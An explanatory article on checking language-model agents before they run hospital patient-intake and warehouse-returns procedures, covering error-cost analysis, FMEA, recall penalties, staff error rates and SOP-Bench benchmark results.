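# Language-model agents in warehouse and clinical operations: what to check before they run procedures

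## Two procedures and the agents that run them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by operating other software. Hospitals and warehouse companies have begun to give such agents routine jobs that staff do from written instructions, such as registering a patient or processing a returned parcel. These jobs are attractive to automate because they are frequent and repetitive. But they also change patients' records, pay out money and put goods back on sale, and a mistake in any of these can go unnoticed for a long time.

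The written instructions are called standard operating procedures, or SOPs. An SOP sets out the steps of a routine job so that people on different shifts and at different sites do it the same way. Amazon Science's *SOP-Bench*, an article about a test of agents on such procedures, mentions a hospital registering a new patient, a logistics team deciding whether a shipment is hazardous and a bank verifying a business customer. An SOP usually contains legal requirements and rules for choosing between outcomes as well as the steps, and it is written for trained readers.

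### How an agent works through a task

An agent's language model receives the text of the SOP and the details of one case. It produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to another system to look something up or change something. The model can only produce text, so ordinary program code around it, known as the harness, runs the call and passes the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

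*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Amazon test, describes two simple agents of this kind. The function-calling agent gets up to ten rounds of the loop. The ReAct agent (from "reasoning" and "acting") writes a short piece of reasoning before each call and gets up to fifteen rounds. Its harness does not accept a final answer until at least one tool has run. Both agents put their decision between fixed markers in the text so that other software can extract it.

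One of the invented patients in the paper's data is a 28-year-old with Aetna insurance. The agent reads her details, calls the tool that checks insurance, gets back "valid" and moves on to her prescription cover. If the tool had returned "invalid" or an error message, the agent would have chosen a different step based on that result, perhaps a second query or a failed registration.

In a fixed script, by contrast, a programmer has chosen every branch in advance. Given the same inputs, the script takes the same path each time, and anyone who can read the code can confirm that the insurance check always comes before registration. But the script can fail on a case nobody foresaw, such as an insurance card in a maiden name. Nandi and colleagues call rule-based automation effective but brittle and labour-intensive, because somebody has to translate the procedure into formal rules. An agent reads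 the procedure much as staff do and may handle the maiden name correctly, but the organisation loses the guarantee that every step happens in order. Two runs on the same case can also differ, because developers commonly leave some randomness in how a model picks its words.

Nobody has to choose just one, because the harness can hold fixed rules of its own. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* describe a small example from a product that Amazon's cloud-computing company sells to clinics. One part of the product suggests billing codes, and the software blocks any output that contains anything besides codes and their modifiers. With a similar rule for patient registration, the harness would not mark a patient as active unless the insurance tool had returned "valid" for that patient, regardless of the model's conclusion.

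### Registering a patient

Nandi and colleagues include a complete SOP for patient intake. Experts drafted it from real practice, and a language model then tidied the draft and generated the tools and patient data. The experts checked the results. A slightly condensed version of the procedure follows.

1. Check the insurance. Open the insurer's portal, verify that cover is active and for which dates, confirm that the clinic is in the insurer's network, and note the patient's share of costs and any treatment that needs authorisation.
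2. Check the prescription benefit. Query the database of drug coverage and note the patient's share of the price and which drugs need approval beforehand.
3. Score the risk. Add up points for smoking, alcohol and exercise, then work out a clinical index from past surgery and chronic conditions.
4. Check the pharmacy. Confirm that the patient's preferred pharmacy belongs to the network.
5. Register the patient. If both insurance results are "valid", the risk levels are acceptable and the pharmacy result is "yes", make the patient active in the electronic health record and file a report with all the results.

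The lifestyle part of the third step combines scores for smoking, alcohol and exercise. Smoking scores 0 for never, 1 for former and 2 for current. Alcohol ranges from 0 for none to 3 for heavy, and exercise from −1 for five or more sessions to 2 for none. If "aggregate" means a simple sum, the total can range from −1 to 7, and the 28-year-old scores 5 because she smokes (2), drinks moderately (2) and exercises once or twice (1).

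The SOP does not explain what a score of 5 means. It requires the lifestyle risk to be "within parameters" but gives no parameters, and it asks for a "comorbidity interaction score" without giving a formula. The sample records help only a little. The 28-year-old has a medium risk level and her registration succeeds. A 51-year-old former smoker who drinks heavily and doesn't exercise scores 6, and his registration fails although his insurance is valid. High risk may be the reason, but the sample leaves out his prescription and pharmacy results, and either could have caused the failure. A new clerk would ask a supervisor for the cutoff, but an agent may simply choose one.

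The first four steps consist almost entirely of looking up, calculating and noting information. The fifth changes the patient's standing with the clinic, which other staff will rely on.

### Processing a return

The warehouse procedure and its figures are invented for illustration. Its early steps resemble the returns bench in *Reverse Logistics, Forward Thinking*, in which the scanner maker Zebra describes its own equipment. At that bench, an employee scans the barcode to match the item to its order, a camera checks for damage, and a printer produces a label for restocking or repair. In our example, the item is a cordless drill with a lithium-ion battery. A customer bought it for £80 and returns it in an opened box on day 18 of a 30-day return period.

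| Step | What happens to the drill | What the agent's tool calls do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the item | An employee scans the barcode and serial number | Read the product record |
| 2. Match it to an order | The order shows one drill at £80, 18 days ago | Read the order and the return policy |
| 3. Inspect it | The employee photographs it and notes light scratches and a sound battery | Read the photographs and notes |
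| 4. Check for a recall or hazard | The serial number goes against the current recall list, and the battery note against the rules for hazardous goods | Read both lists |
| 5. Grade it | Grade B: opened, complete, working | Write the grade to the return |
| 6. Refund the customer | £80 goes back to the customer's card | Send a payment |
| 7. Restock or dispose | The drill goes to the open-box shelf | Change the stock count and print a label |
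| 8. Record the case | The file holds the scans, photographs, grade and refund | Write the case file |

The agent never handles the drill, and its only information about the battery comes from the employee's notes and the camera images. A careless inspection at step 3 therefore makes every later decision unreliable, however well the model reasons. The order of the steps matters too. An agent that skipped step 4 could put a recalled drill back on sale, even if it refunded the right amount to the right customer and kept its records in order.

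### What the written steps leave out

A second patient-intake procedure, from the University of North Texas Health Science Center, shows what SOPs can leave out. It tells the operator to verify the patient's insurance in step four and again in step six. Nandi and colleagues point out that the document explains neither how to do this nor why it comes up twice, and they report that the ambiguity confused language models in their experiments. According to Amazon Science, anyone who has worked an intake desk knows that the first check confirms the patient's cover with the insurer, while the second confirms that the patient's details are correct in the clinic's own system.

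Suppose the patient's membership number ends in 4471 and someone at the desk typed 4417. An agent that mistakes the sixth step for a repeat of the fourth may query the insurer again with the number from the card, get "valid" again and carry on, having arguably followed every written instruction. Another agent may skip the sixth step as redundant. Either way, the wrong number stays in the clinic's system, and the clinic finds out when the insurer rejects a claim.

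It is easy to rewrite the step as "compare the name and membership number in our record with the insurer's reply." Finding such steps in advance is harder, because the people who know what an unclear step means have usually stopped noticing that it is unclear. Sitting beside a clerk and asking why at each step would probably find more of them than rereading the document. The return procedure also has gaps. For example, "match it to an order" does not cover a customer who owns two identical drills and sends back the older one, though an employee who checks serial numbers would catch it.

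A fix made in one organisation may not help another. Nandi and colleagues compare the Texas document with a registration SOP from St. Luke's University Health Network. A language model rated the three-page Texas version moderately ambiguous and the seven-page St. Luke's version low in ambiguity. People with long experience of SOPs checked these ratings, which are still rough, but the two institutions have clearly written very different instructions for similar work.

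### What is in use in late 2026

Vendors use the word "agent" for products that differ greatly in what they can change. Some only talk or make suggestions, and a person then acts. Others write to records directly. Most available figures come from the companies that sell the products or from their customers.

Memorial Hermann, a hospital system in Houston, uses an assistant called Art, from the health-records company Epic, to draft messages that explain test results. Clinicians review and edit each draft before sending it. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports more than 55,000 messages written with Art's help, and 32% fewer follow-up messages from patients when the clinician started from a draft. If clinicians mostly use the drafts for straightforward results, some of that difference is due to the simpler results rather than to Art.

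Blue Yonder's *Warehouse Ops* describes a warehouse agent that explains late shipments and recommends responses. Blue Yonder states that the agent "does not modify data or commit transactions", but the same listing also mentions an ability to start permitted actions in the linked warehouse system and to stream work to the floor autonomously. A buyer would want to know exactly which actions those are, since work that reaches the floor because of an agent has real effects whichever program commits the change. Manhattan Associates (2026), another supplier of warehouse software, distinguishes more openly between interactive agents that guide employees and autonomous agents that find and fix operational problems. The customer it quotes, the power-management company Eaton, mentions insights and recommendations.

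Amazon Connect Health, the clinic product with the billing codes, goes further because it can act on a patient's behalf. AWS put it on sale in March 2026, with five agents according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026), and in November expanded what it can do on patients' phone calls. According to AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Health*, the agent can verify a caller's identity, book or cancel appointments, take requests for repeat prescriptions and send password-reset links. The function that answers questions about parking or opening hours only gives information. Each health system decides whether the agent books appointments directly or only passes the patient's preferences to staff. Requests for controlled drugs always go to a pharmacist.

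Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports the results that AWS cites. At UC San Diego Health, the product saves about one minute on calls that average four, or some 630 staff hours a week. That implies nearly 38,000 calls a week, or about two million a year, which is plausible for an organisation that AWS credits with 3.2 million patient interactions annually. These figures don't measure whether the agent identified the right patient. Temple Health in Philadelphia began with one narrow function, verifying callers, and has used the product for this on thousands of calls a week since June. It plans to add prescriptions and password resets.

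Artera, which sells patient-messaging software, makes the product closest to the intake procedure. *Artera Launches Agentic Patient Intake and Real-Time Intake Hub* (Pennic, 2026) describes agents that collect personal and insurance details by text message, web or voice before a visit and write them directly into the health record. Incomplete or mismatched records go to a screen where staff resolve them. Artera's launch figures describe the problem the product is meant to solve. For example, 56% of healthcare providers name errors in patient information as a primary cause of denied claims. The figures don't cover how often Artera's agents make such errors, which a clinic needs to know before it lets them write to its records.

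Other companies are at an earlier stage. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports trials of agents that navigate health-record systems and insurers' portals for work such as referrals and prior authorisations. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October Epic began to let its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications. An error by one of these agents can therefore affect more systems. In mid-2026 Oracle, a rival supplier of health-record systems, said that its agents for registration and insurance checks were planned.

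Software agents for returns look less mature than those for patient intake. Loop (2026), which sells returns software to online shops, listed an agent for processing returns as "coming soon" in the spring. Narvar, a competitor, presents its agent as a direction for retailers, in which the agent resolves returns and other post-sale problems autonomously within each retailer's policies.

The robots are further along. Post & Parcel's *First milestone in partnership to scale AI-powered returns handling across Europe* (2026) describes two-armed robots from the German firm Sereact that now sort returned clothes for the fashion retailer Zalando and the logistics company CEVA in Greven, Germany, and Świebodzin, Poland. The companies say the robots can identify, grasp and sort garments they have never handled before, without training on each article. This is the partners' own account, and Zalando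 became an investor in Sereact in July. Picking a crumpled dress out of a bag is also a different skill from deciding whether to refund its buyer. A warehouse could automate either task and leave the other to people, and good results from the robot would not be evidence about the software.

### Assurance

Before handing over either procedure, an organisation needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that the agent will do what is required in a stated use. A good average score is not enough, because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 returns and get 980 right, a score of 98% (again, illustrative figures). The first agent's 20 mistakes are refunds that are a pound too high, while the second agent's are recalled drills put back on the shelf.

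The stated use matters as much as the score. Amazon Science warns that a single benchmark result is very little help in predicting how an agent will perform on a different procedure, and a warehouse that switches from dresses to power tools is using a different procedure. For the drill, a claim worth testing might be that the agent can process opened power tools worth up to £100 and returned within 30 days, if the current recall list shows no match and a person has examined the battery. Staff would handle every other return. Someone who doubts the claim can ask for the evidence behind each condition.

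## Working out what each error would cost

The claim about opened power tools sets conditions for recalls and the battery, but none for scratches or a misprinted shelf label. Whoever wrote it had judged some errors to be worse than others. An organisation can make that judgement openly by going through the procedure step by step and writing down what could go wrong, who would suffer, whether anyone could undo the damage and how soon someone would notice.

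### Listing the errors

For the returned drill, the list might begin as follows. These entries are only examples, and a real list would have several errors for each step.

| Step | What could go wrong | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | The scan picks up the serial number of another drill | The next buyer, if the real one is on a recall list | Yes, until the drill is sold | Perhaps never |
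| 2. Match | The agent picks the newer of two identical orders | The retailer, which refunds a late return | Yes, before payment | At an audit |
| 3. Inspect | The box holds a cheaper drill | The retailer | Rarely, after the refund | When the next buyer opens the box |
| 4. Recall check | The agent skips the list or reads an old copy | The next buyer | Only until the drill is sold | Possibly after a fire |
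| 5. Grade | Grade B instead of A | The retailer, by a few pounds | Yes, until the drill is sold | Perhaps never |
| 6. Refund | The payment goes out twice, or short | The retailer or the customer | Usually | Within days if short |
| 7. Restock | The stock count is wrong | Whoever orders a drill that isn't there | Yes | At the next count |
| 8. Record | The photographs are missing | Whoever has to settle a later dispute | No, once the drill has gone | When someone opens the file |

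The last column affects how an organisation should count its errors. A customer who receives £8 instead of £80 will probably call within days, but one who receives £80 twice may never mention it. A warehouse that measures refund errors by counting complaints will therefore miss many overpayments.

How long an error stays hidden also depends on how often the organisation checks for errors. For decades warehouses checked their stock only twice a year, according to PYMNTS's *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (2026), and errors could go unnoticed for months. After the retailer GNC switched to frequent counts by drone, the number of items that its system showed in stock but nobody could find fell from several hundred a day to about 98. The same restocking error costs less in a warehouse that counts often, because fewer customers order the missing item before someone corrects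 the record.

The list also has to cover every way goods can leave the building. *Home Depot Agrees to Pay $5.7 Million Civil Penalty* (2017), an announcement by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes recalled goods that the chain sold through its tills, service desks and website, and others that left as donations or as salvage from its returns centres. If the warehouse checks for recalls only when it puts a drill back on the shelf, it will miss a recalled drill that goes into a pallet of salvage.

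### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard method for making such a list is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Aerospace and car manufacturers use it widely, and healthcare organisations have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, summarise the usual steps. An organisation chooses a process, usually a risky one, and brings together people from the professions that work on it. They draw a flowchart and list the failures that could happen at each point, with their causes and effects. They then score each failure, rank them by score and recommend changes.

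Shebl and her colleagues also tested how good the results were. In 2009 a team at each of two large English teaching hospitals analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists found the same main steps the teams had drawn. The lists of failures were less complete. Of 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over three years, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had listed. A consultant who reviewed the work noticed that it also left out checking for allergies.

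The numbers are small, and only three outside reviewers replied. Still, the same gap could easily occur in patient intake. The intake steps listed earlier don't mention allergies, so a team that follows them closely may never think of allergies. Complaints, incident reports and rejected insurance claims from the past year would help fill out the list.

The scoring is harder to defend, because it can give a serious error and a minor one the same priority. Teams usually rate severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 10, where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Suppose a team rates "restocks a recalled drill" 9 for severity, 2 for probability and 8 for detectability, and rates "refunds a pound too much" 2, 9 and 8. Both errors score 144.

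This happens because the scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, describe several odd results. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of the three scores. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives 192, and so does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8, but one extra point of severity raises the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.

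Hospitals don't agree on what counts as a high number either. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists 65, 150 and 212.5 as cut-offs for high risk, and one of the studies scored severity only from 1 to 5. Multiplying the scores is still common. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses this method and describes the result as a basis for objective comparison.

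An organisation can keep the flowchart and the list and drop the multiplication. The severity score is useful for sorting errors into severity classes, groups with similar consequences that the organisation counts and limits separately. Probabilities and amounts of money are better than scores for ranking errors that cost money, because $200 is twice $100, whereas scores may not be proportional to losses.

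### The expected cost of a case

The calculation adds up every type of error and then the cost of the precautions:

Expected cost per case = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + r + d

Here p₁ is the probability that a case ends in the first type of error, and c₁ is the average cost of that error, including the work of putting it right. Likewise, p₂ and c₂ describe the second type, and so on. The average cost of staff review per case is r, and the average cost of delay is d. Only errors that take effect count towards p. If an agent tries to make a wrong payment in 10 cases out of 1,000 and the harness blocks nine of them, p is 0.001. The calculation therefore accounts for detectability through the measured share of errors caught, and doesn't need a separate score for it.

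Suppose two agents each process 10,000 returns (all figures are illustrative and in US dollars). Agent A makes 300 errors, such as wrong grades and small refund mistakes, which cost $8 each. The total is $2,400, or 24 cents per return. Agent B makes 100 errors. Ninety-five cost $8 each, but in the other five the agent restocks a recalled or hazardous item, which costs $5,000 each time. The total is $25,760, or about $2.58 per return. Agent B's errors cost more than ten times as much as agent A's, even though agent B is right 99% of the time and agent A is right 97% of the time.

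Five serious errors in 10,000 items is a misleadingly low rate, because most returned goods are not under recall and so give an agent no chance to make this mistake. If 50 of the items were recalled or hazardous, agent B let through one in ten of them.

Human review may lower agent B's total. Suppose a person checks one return in ten, and each check costs $1.20 in staff time plus 50 cents in storage and customer calls while the return waits. Averaged over all returns, r is 12 cents and d is 5 cents, which adds up to $1,700. If the reviews catch four of the five dangerous items, agent B's total falls to $7,460, still about three times agent A's. But if ordinary code compares every serial number with the recall list and stops all five, agent B costs $760 plus the cost of running the check. That makes it the better agent, with no change to the model.

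### What recalled goods have cost retailers

The $5,000 is invented, but it can be compared with real penalties. US federal law prohibits the sale of products under a publicly announced recall, and the CPSC can seek civil penalties from retailers that sell them. CPSC's *Meijer Agrees to Pay 2 Million Dollar Civil Penalty* describes the case most like our warehouse. Meijer, a Michigan store chain, distributed recalled goods through a system it ran with a contractor. According to CPSC staff, Meijer received information about the products the contractor handled but did not act to stop the sales. The settlement required a compliance programme specifically for reverse logistics (the handling of returned goods).

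Two other retailers agreed to comparable penalties. Most of the recalled items sold by Best Buy, an electronics chain, were cameras (CPSC, *Best Buy Agrees to Pay $3.8 Million Civil Penalty*, 2016). Most of the recalled-product sales by TJX, which owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, were of products recalled because infants could suffocate (CPSC, *TJX Agrees to Pay $13 Million Civil Penalty*, 2022). All four retailers settled charges of knowingly selling recalled goods, and none admitted to it.

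| Retailer | Penalty | Recalled items sold | Penalty per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meijer | $2 million | about 1,700 | about $1,200 |
| Home Depot | $5.7 million | about 2,816 | about $2,000 |
| Best Buy | $3.8 million | about 600 | about $6,300 |
| TJX | $13 million | about 1,200 | about $10,800 |

A low overall error rate did not protect Home Depot from a penalty. The *CPSC Recall Snapshot*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the company sold millions of products over the same four years. Many people questioned whether so few items justified such a penalty, and the CPSC's acting chairman wanted to reduce it to $1 million.

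LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) reports that settlements have become fewer over the past decade, but that the median penalty rose from roughly $7.2 million in 2015–2020 to over $9.3 million in 2020–2025. The maximum is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series, under CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The CPSC revises these amounts every five years, next in December 2026. A bill now before the Senate would remove the limit for a related series. The summary from the Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), mentions two penalties from this year, of $16.875 million and $14.15 million. Both were for failing to report a hazard promptly, so they are a poor guide to what restocking a drill would cost.

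Products with lithium-ion batteries, like our drills, accounted for about 12% of the regulator's recalls and 29% of its safety warnings between January and September 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Consumer Products Retailer Needs to Know About the CPSC*. The law firm notes that a retailer may also be liable for injuries, which the penalties per item don't include.

The table can also overstate the expected cost of a restocked item, because it includes only retailers that the CPSC pursued. If one restocked item in twenty led to a cost of $5,000, the expected cost of each would be $250. Agent B's errors would then cost $2,010, less than agent A's $2,400. The two agents' errors would cost the same at about $328 per item. A retailer that considered only its own expected losses could therefore prefer the agent that puts dangerous goods back on sale.

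### Limits instead of prices

For errors that can injure someone, limiting how often they happen is usually safer than putting a price on each one. The warehouse might require that the agent restock no more than one recalled item per 10,000 returns, however much it saves elsewhere. Agent B fails this requirement whatever price is put on each recalled item it restocks.

The case for limits is strongest when errors can harm patients. If a clinic puts a price on a severe allergic reaction, the savings from enough quick registrations can offset it in the formula, even though the patient who has the reaction doesn't receive those savings. The price would also be a guess. Multiplying a small, uncertain probability by a large, uncertain cost can give almost any answer, and an organisation that wants to use the agent may be tempted to choose a convenient one.

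Setting a limit on an error implicitly puts a price on preventing it. Suppose a clinic spends $1 on a second look at each of 10,000 patient matches, and this prevents two mistakes (again, illustrative figures). It has paid $5,000 for each mistake avoided. This sum is worth doing, because it would be strange for the same clinic to refuse a $500 measure that prevented an equally dangerous error. But the clinic can do it after setting its limits, when it uses the formula to choose among the agents and safeguards that meet them. The number of test cases needed to show that an agent meets a limit depends on how rare the error must be.

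### The same exercise for patient intake

Four errors show how much the consequences of one registration can differ.

| Error | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient matched | Both patients, whose histories get mixed | Only partly, if a clinician has acted on the record | Perhaps months later | Limit |
| Allergy omitted | The patient | Not after a reaction | At the next careful check, or at the reaction | Limit |
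| Valid insurance rejected | The patient, who waits, and the clinic | Usually | Often the same day, when the patient objects | Price, plus a limit where care is urgent |
| Field misspelt | Mostly the clinic | Yes | When a search or a claim fails | Price, unless the field identifies the patient |

The last row needs its exception because a misspelling can cause a mismatch. A misspelled street name may only delay the mail, but a misspelled surname can make an existing patient look new, and the clinic then opens a second record for the same person. If only one record lists the patient's allergy, a clinician who opens the other may miss it, which is dangerous. Severity classes should therefore depend on the consequences of an error in the particular field, since "typing error" is too broad to be a class.

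Some of these costs have published estimates. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* cites earlier reports that 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates and that up to 92% of these result from human error at registration. Duplicates reportedly add an average of $1,950 per inpatient stay and more than $800 per emergency visit. The paper also attributes about 33% of denied insurance claims to errors in identifying patients, at a cost to the US health system of over $6 billion a year. These figures were not tested in the paper, so a clinic would get a better estimate from its own denied claims.

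The 33% is a share of denied claims, whereas Artera's 56% is a share of providers. According to Artera's announcement, as reported by Pennic, 28% of patients experience delays in care because of problems with insurance checks. For them, a wrongly rejected policy does more harm than a phone call would, and a clinic that counts only its own lost revenue will leave out the delay in their care.

### Fraud and delay in returns

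The example of agents A and B also leaves out customers who cheat. Retailers expected Americans to return goods worth $849.9 billion in 2025, or 15.8% of annual sales, according to the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). Retailers that track fraud estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent. Most of them had seen increases in empty boxes, in customers overstating how many items they sent back, and in decoys, which are cheaper or counterfeit items returned in place of the real ones.

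If 9% of returns of an £80 drill were fraudulent and an agent refunded every one of those, the loss would be an average of £7.20 per return, far more than the few cents that agent A's ordinary errors cost. The 9% is retailers' estimate for all kinds of goods, and the federation produced its figures with Happy Returns, which sells returns services. Singsit (2026), in *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*, reports another company's count of £29 million over 11 months, but those returns were only potentially fraudulent. Even at a tenth of the federation's rate, the loss would be 72 pence per return, so missed fraud belongs on the list with its own probability.

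The cost estimate should also cover honest customers whom the agent accuses of fraud. In the federation's survey, 71% of shoppers said that a poor returns experience would make them less likely to buy from the same retailer again. An agent can reduce missed fraud by refusing more refunds, which will look like an improvement if nobody counts the wrongful refusals.

Sending doubtful returns to staff avoids some of these mistakes but takes time. About half of the retailers already need six to ten days to restock a returned item, and 40% have had to prioritize outgoing orders over returns because they lacked warehouse capacity. The queue may already be long when a drill is sent for review, so d in the formula should reflect the length of that queue on a busy day.

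### How often staff make the same errors

Whether an agent's error rate is acceptable depends largely on how often staff make errors now. Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for staff running either of our two procedures, but error rates on related tasks give some idea of the range.

Clinicians order treatment for the right patient more than 99.9% of the time, according to studies cited in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. In emergency departments, the error rate may reach 2 per 1,000. Clinicians place so many orders that even a rate below 1 in 1,000 would mean about 600,000 orders a year for the wrong patient in the United States. An agent that matched patients correctly 99% of the time would make at least ten times as many errors per case as clinicians at that rate make per order.

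Identity mistakes at registration may be somewhat more common. *Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, a case study of the country's national patient index, describes a large healthcare provider that handled about 400 identities a day in 2018 and reported 426 anomalies over the year, or about 0.3%. Spelling mistakes caused 29% of the anomalies, and switching between married and family names caused another 29%. An agent that reliably matches patients to their records when their card shows a maiden name could therefore improve on current practice, if it doesn't merge the records of two people who share a name.

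Errors in single fields are even more frequent. *Consistency and accuracy of diagnostic cancer codes generated by automated registration* compares 2,959 automatically registered cases from a cancer registry in the Italian province of Varese with manual registration. It reports differences in 1.6% of surnames, 2.8% of first names and 1.2% of birth dates. Most were trivial, and the comparison alone can't establish which version was wrong. *Adherence to secondary prophylaxis for rheumatic heart disease is underestimated* found a mean error rate of 8% in a register of penicillin treatment, ranging from 3% to 18% between sites. Because rates vary this much, measuring the error rate of one's own staff is more useful than relying on a published average.

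Error counts also depend on how the errors are found. Luxembourg's 426 anomalies are only the ones that somebody reported. *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found that 17.8% of 445 surveyed patients had noticed errors in their own records, including in personal details and medication. If a hospital checks every case the agent handles but relies on complaints to find its employees' mistakes, the agent will look worse than it is. In a fair comparison, the same reviewers check samples of the agent's and the employees' work without knowing who did it.

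Improving current practice can also raise the standard the agent has to meet. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, used withdrawn and re-entered orders as a sign of wrong-patient errors. The odds of such an event were 40% lower when the record showed the patient's photograph. This association doesn't prove that the photographs caused the difference, but a clinic considering an agent because its staff mix up patients could try photographs first, then compare the agent with the improved process.

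### Sorting the steps

Once the organisation knows the possible errors, their consequences and the staff rates, it can decide who or what should do each part of the work. Fixed code suits decisions that follow from reliable data by an exact rule, especially where a mistake would be serious. The agent suits work with untidy text or unexpected cases, if its mistakes would do little harm and someone will find them while they can still be corrected. A person should make any decision that needs judgement if a mistake could injure someone or would be hard to reverse.

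| | Warehouse return | Patient intake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Compare the serial number with the recall list; limit the refund to the price paid; check the 30 days | Add up the lifestyle score; compare the membership number with the insurer's reply; block registration unless both insurance results are "valid" |
| Agent | Find the order for a parcel without paperwork; suggest a grade; write the case file | Ask the patient for missing details; notice that a surname may be a maiden name |
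| Person | Examine the battery; decide on a suspected decoy | Decide whether two similar records belong to one patient; settle conflicting information about an allergy |

One step of the written procedure can fall into more than one row. In the recall and hazard check, for example, code handles the serial number and a person handles the battery. A Happy Returns warehouse in California divides its fraud checks similarly. In WSOC TV's *Warehouse uses AI to fight fraudulent returns* (2026), a product manager explains that the AI flags a suspected mismatch and a human decides whether the flag is correct. The escalation threshold determines how suspicious a return must look before it goes to a person.

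Fixed code can also fail. CPSC staff charged that Best Buy had failed to block some recalled products permanently because its records wrongly showed none in stock. The company reactivated other blocked product codes too early, and in a few cases someone overrode the block. A recall block in our warehouse should therefore apply whether or not our records show the drill in stock, and neither the agent nor an employee should be able to lift it alone. The recall list must also be current, since LexBlog reports that annual recalls rose by nearly 93% between 2021 and 2025.

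Code also can't supply a rule that nobody has written, such as the cutoff for lifestyle risk at intake. Until someone with clinical authority sets it, a patient who scores 5 or 6 should go to a person. Once the cutoff exists, one line of code can compare a score with it.

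## What benchmark scores show about procedure-following

Sorting the steps leaves some work for the agent, such as finding the order for a parcel without paperwork or asking a patient for missing details. Before an organisation pays for its own tests, it can look up how agents have done on similar work. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known correct answers. How far that score applies to a returns bench or an intake desk depends on how researchers built the test and what they counted as success.

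### How SOP-Bench works

SOP-Bench, the source of the patient-intake procedure, is the benchmark closest to our two examples. Nandi and colleagues assembled 2,411 tasks from 12 procedures, including classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and verifying business customers. Each task is one case, such as one patient to register. The procedure for spotting abuse of a referral scheme has an easy and a hard version, so the results cover 13 sets of tasks.

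Experts drafted and checked all 12 with a language model's help, as they did the intake procedure. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from 2024, generated the test cases, the correct answers and 122 software tools. Experts also worked with it to add clutter like that in real instructions, including irrelevant details, ambiguous wording and tools that look suitable but aren't needed. According to Nandi and colleagues, SOP-Maze, another benchmark of business procedures, lacks the tools and known answers needed to test an agent.

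The researchers ran the function-calling and ReAct agents with 11 language models, eight of them versions of Claude. The other three came from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They used the function-calling design only with Claude, which makes 19 combinations of model and design. For each procedure they define three measures:

- Execution completion rate = n_c ÷ n
- Conditional task success rate = n_a ÷ n_c
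- Task success rate = n_a ÷ n

Here n is the number of tasks, n_c is the number the agent marked as complete, and n_a is the number it completed correctly. The task success rate is the product of the other two rates.

Agents with the same task success rate can differ greatly in how many mistakes they make and how much work they leave for staff. Suppose two agents are each given 100 returns and process 76 correctly, a success rate of 76%. The first completes 80 returns, four of them incorrectly, and leaves the other 20 for staff. The second completes all 100, 24 of them incorrectly.

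### Two easy procedures with very different scores

Three experts rated each procedure's difficulty from 1 to 10, considering how easy it was to understand, how much it left unsaid and how much reasoning it took. They rated patient intake and warehouse package inspection the two easiest in the set. The table also includes dangerous goods, because the drill's battery raises a similar question.

| | Patient intake | Warehouse package inspection | Dangerous goods |
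|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90 | 200 | 327 |
| Tools | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Experts' difficulty rating | 4.33 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Average task success rate | 88.1% | 43.5% | about 70% |
| Best task success rate | 100% | 69% | 87% |

Even the best setup failed nearly a third of the package inspections, which the experts' ratings did not predict. Claude 3.5's ratings look more accurate for warehouse inspection (9) and intake (7), but it also gave a 9 to the hard version of the referral procedure, on which Claude 4 Opus scored 98% in one design and 96% in the other. A supervisor who calls a job easy is probably right about how a new clerk would find it, but that is weak evidence of how an agent will perform.

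Claude 4.1 Opus got all 90 intake cases right in both designs, which is surprising because the procedure never gives the cutoff for lifestyle risk. The tools probably explain this. The procedure requires six results, from the insurance check to the final registration status, and the agent has six tools, with the answer to every tool call stored in advance. If each tool returns one of the six results, the agent never has to work out a risk level or choose a cutoff. It only has to call the right tools with the right details and copy the answers into its report. If a clinic wants the agent to do the scoring itself, the test may not have covered that. Ninety correct cases are also too few to rule out an error rate of one in 40 patients.

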